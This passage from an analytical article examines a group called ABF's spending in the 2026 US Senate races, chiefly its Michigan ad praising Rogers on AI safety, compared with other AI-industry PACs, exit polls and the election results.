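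These reports can change. WinSenate marked its production cost as an estimate, and groups can file amendments, which replace the earlier versions in trackers such as the one described in Transformer's *About This Tracker*. White and Gil published their figures on 4 November, but according to Gage, the committees' post-election reports were not due until 3 December, so ABF's total could still change.

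The totals could also miss some of ABF's spending, because ads that don't expressly ask for votes may not have to be disclosed. NOTUS's *Michigan Democrats Allege ‘Dark Money’ Group Violated TV Ad Rules* covers a dispute over the Senate Opportunity Fund, a nonprofit that spent about $349,000 between March and June on an ad helpful to Rogers. The ad's language did not expressly ask anyone to vote for him, but Democrats argued that showing his campaign's web address at the end amounted to doing so, and that the fund should therefore have disclosed the spending.

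It was harder for ABF to avoid disclosing television ads. In the 60 days before a general election, groups that spend more than $10,000 on broadcast, cable or satellite ads naming a federal candidate generally have to report them, even if the ads never ask for a vote. The rule does not cover online ads. Groups report the ads it does cover in a separate category, so a count of independent expenditures would leave them out. ABF could therefore have spent more than White's figure, but there is no evidence that it did.

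### ABF's share of the outside money

ABF was a minor spender in Michigan, whatever the exact figure. Gil reports that the Senate Leadership Fund spent $47 million on the race and Elon Musk's America PAC spent $9 million. The table compares $1 million for ABF with the totals Semblen had compiled by 2 November.

| Outside spending in the Michigan race | Total | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
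| For Rogers | $50.7 million | 2.0% |
| Against El-Sayed | $153.3 million | 0.7% |
| For Rogers and against El-Sayed together | $204.0 million | 0.5% |
| For and against both candidates | $300.2 million | 0.3% |

The total against El-Sayed probably includes attacks from the Democratic primary. The Senate Leadership Fund and America PAC account for at most about $56 million of it, which leaves nearly $100 million from other groups. Many of the largest outside spenders in Michigan had backed Haley Stevens in that primary. AdImpact's *Michigan Senate Primary Ad Analysis* found that outside groups paid for $60.5 million of the advertising on her side, and some of that was presumably spent attacking El-Sayed.

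A rough correction makes little difference to ABF's share. If Semblen's total includes all $60.5 million, and the total for Rogers includes the $10.7 million that Bridge Michigan had counted before the primary, subtracting both leaves $132.8 million of outside money on Rogers's side in the general election. ABF's share would then be about 0.8 percent.

Rogers's side had about twice as much outside money as El-Sayed's, $204.0 million to $96.2 million, before any correction for the primary. This gap overstates Rogers's advantage because El-Sayed's own campaign had raised $53.8 million by mid-October, while Rogers's had raised $23.0 million by a slightly later date. A dollar from El-Sayed's campaign also bought more airtime than a dollar from ABF, because stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election but can charge outside groups much more.

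### Maine, Iowa and Kansas

ABF's next largest recorded campaign was for Susan Collins, a five-term Republican senator from Maine. White puts the spending at $810,000, which is also her figure for the crypto group in Michigan, probably by coincidence.

ABF had a much bigger presence in Maine than in Michigan. According to Semblen's *Maine Senate 2026*, outside groups had reported spending only $8.2 million to support Collins and $73.4 million to oppose her Democratic opponent, Troy Jackson. ABF's spending equaled almost a tenth of the money for Collins and about 1 percent of the two sums combined. It also spent nearly six times as much per resident as in Michigan, roughly 58 cents compared with 10 cents. If ABF's advertising could help a Republican, it was more likely to do so in Maine, but Collins lost.

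In Iowa, ABF spent $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson, a Republican congresswoman running for the Senate. Digital Freedom Fund, a crypto group financed by the Winklevoss twins, spent about four times as much in the same race. Hinson lost to the Democrat Josh Turek.

ABF's message to voters in Maine and Iowa is unconfirmed. Its ads there might have repeated the Michigan message about AI safety or not mentioned AI at all, so it would be a mistake to treat the three races as tests of the same argument.

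ABF's message in Kansas is better known than its Michigan one and was almost the opposite. The group spent $81,000 supporting Senator Roger Marshall with an ad that warned about Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez regulating AI. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants more regulation, was putting $2.5 million into ads against Marshall and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Marshall lost to Adam Hamilton in a state that had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1932.

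The four campaigns total about $2.06 million, half of it in Michigan. Congress.wiki lists one lobbying filing for ABF and no reported lobbying expenditures, so federal lobbying does not obviously account for the rest of ABF's announced budget.

### How other AI groups advertised

ABF's Michigan ad was unusual in discussing AI, since Koltai found that ads funded by the AI industry often don't mention it. She used Google's public archive of political ads, with examples from searches covering 1 January to 23 October, and traced the ads' funding through FEC filings.

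The structure of the two main networks helps explain how they could do this. Leading the Future sent $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Public First Action gave $15.4 million to a super PAC for Democrats and $7.9 million to one for Republicans. Each group could then talk about whatever its party's voters cared about. In Texas, the Public First network paid for ads supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. Neither example that Koltai shows mentions AI.

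A group that opposes AI regulation has a reason to avoid the subject, because most voters disagree with it. But Public First, which had the more popular position, sometimes avoided the subject too, perhaps because its strategists concluded that other issues moved more votes. In Michigan, ABF campaigned on AI safeguards, at least in the ad it gave to Breitbart. Koltai's study covers online video, so television ads might differ, although campaigns often use the same ads in both places.

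The big AI networks also largely stayed out of close general elections. By Sledge's count, they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. The $50.7 million is unrelated to Semblen's identical total for Rogers. By 29 October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

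Sledge attributes the retreat to the industry noticing how much the public disliked it. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. A more ordinary explanation is that money has more effect in primaries, which have fewer voters and often decide who will hold a safe seat. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, according to Gage, so a shortage of cash does not explain the retreat.

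*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats, about $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. ABF's spending on its four campaigns equaled about 7 percent of the Republican total, so the group was a small spender even on the Republican side.

ABF's ad was unusual in being about the dangers of AI, but its choice to praise Rogers was more typical. Of the $28.8 million that AI groups spent to help Republicans, only $838,000 went to opposing other candidates. To help Democrats, they spent $14.5 million on opposing other candidates.

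### The result

El-Sayed beat Rogers on 3 November. The final margin is unconfirmed.

Democrats took control of the House and the Senate, and Gage reports that they flipped more than 40 House seats. Their Senate candidates won in Texas, Ohio and South Carolina, as well as in the four states where ABF had spent money.

Other Michigan Republicans also lost. Bill Huizenga, whom Trump had talked out of running against Rogers, lost his House seat despite support from the crypto industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Tom Barrett, who had joined the Republican turn against data centres in August, lost too. Any explanation that attributes Rogers's defeat to his AI policy or to ABF would also have to account for these losses.

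Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost, and that Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The description fits Leading the Future, which lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. But most of the Republicans backed by Public First, whose network favours regulation, also lost.

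### The exit poll

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, who cites Politico. The full wording of the question is unconfirmed. A voter can call several issues a major factor, so the figure is consistent with campaign reporters having seen no sign in September of AI overtaking the economy as an issue.

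The question also combines two subjects that the Michigan campaign kept fairly separate, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about human extinction could give the same answer. Gage reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, which is good evidence that concern about electricity bills moved votes. There was no equivalent direct vote on frontier AI safety, the subject of ABF's ad.

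We also can't tell from the 56 percent figure which candidates those voters preferred. In Michigan they could have chosen El-Sayed for his proposed pause on AI development, or Rogers for his moratorium on data centres. Connecting the poll to ABF's campaign would require results for Michigan, separate questions about AI and data centres, and data on how the people who named each issue voted. Even then, voters might have formed their views before they saw the ad.

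### Whether the ad made a difference

The election result doesn't show whether ABF's ad slightly narrowed Rogers's loss, slightly widened it, or had no effect on the margin, because nobody knows how he would have done without the ad.

The Public First network is a useful comparison, though far from a controlled one. It supported candidates from both parties because of their views on AI. Gage lists four of its Democrats who won and four of its Republicans who lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception among the Republicans. The network had the same aims in supporting both parties' candidates, so party explains the pattern better than AI policy does. ABF supported only Republicans, which in 2026 made a poor record likely regardless of the content of its ads.

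Gage applies the same caution to groups on the winning side. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance campaign against candidates they see as friendly to the AI industry. They opposed ten candidates between them, including Husted, whom both targeted, and all ten lost. Most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the Democratic wave. By the same reasoning, ABF's four losses should not be blamed on its ads.

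A group's win rate mostly reflects which races it enters, because it can build an excellent record by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In Michigan, ABF spent on a race where its money had a chance of affecting the result.

Based on the vote counts in Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate, Michigan election, 2024*, Rogers would have won his previous race if about 9,500 of Slotkin's voters, or one in every 590 people who voted, had switched to him. A $1 million campaign would have had to win them over at a cost of about $105 each. That cost is not absurd on its face, and a small ad campaign can in principle decide a very close race. But a shift of that size is a fraction of a percentage point, far too small to detect in ordinary polling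 or to separate from the effect of $200 million of other advertising for the same side.

ABF could have measured the ad's effect by running it in randomly chosen parts of Michigan and comparing changes in support for Rogers there with changes in the rest of the state. A cheaper method would have been to show the ad to a random half of a survey sample and ask everyone how they planned to vote. The survey would not have measured how quickly people forget an ad or how easily they miss one among hundreds, but it could have shown whether the message persuaded anyone. No such test of the Michigan ad is publicly known.

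Besides winning votes, ABF may have wanted to earn the candidates' gratitude or persuade other Republicans to take up AI safety. Those Republicans may have learned that a conservative group would pay to praise them for talking about it. But all four Senate candidates ABF is recorded as supporting lost, so even if they are grateful, none of them will be in the next Senate to vote on an AI bill.
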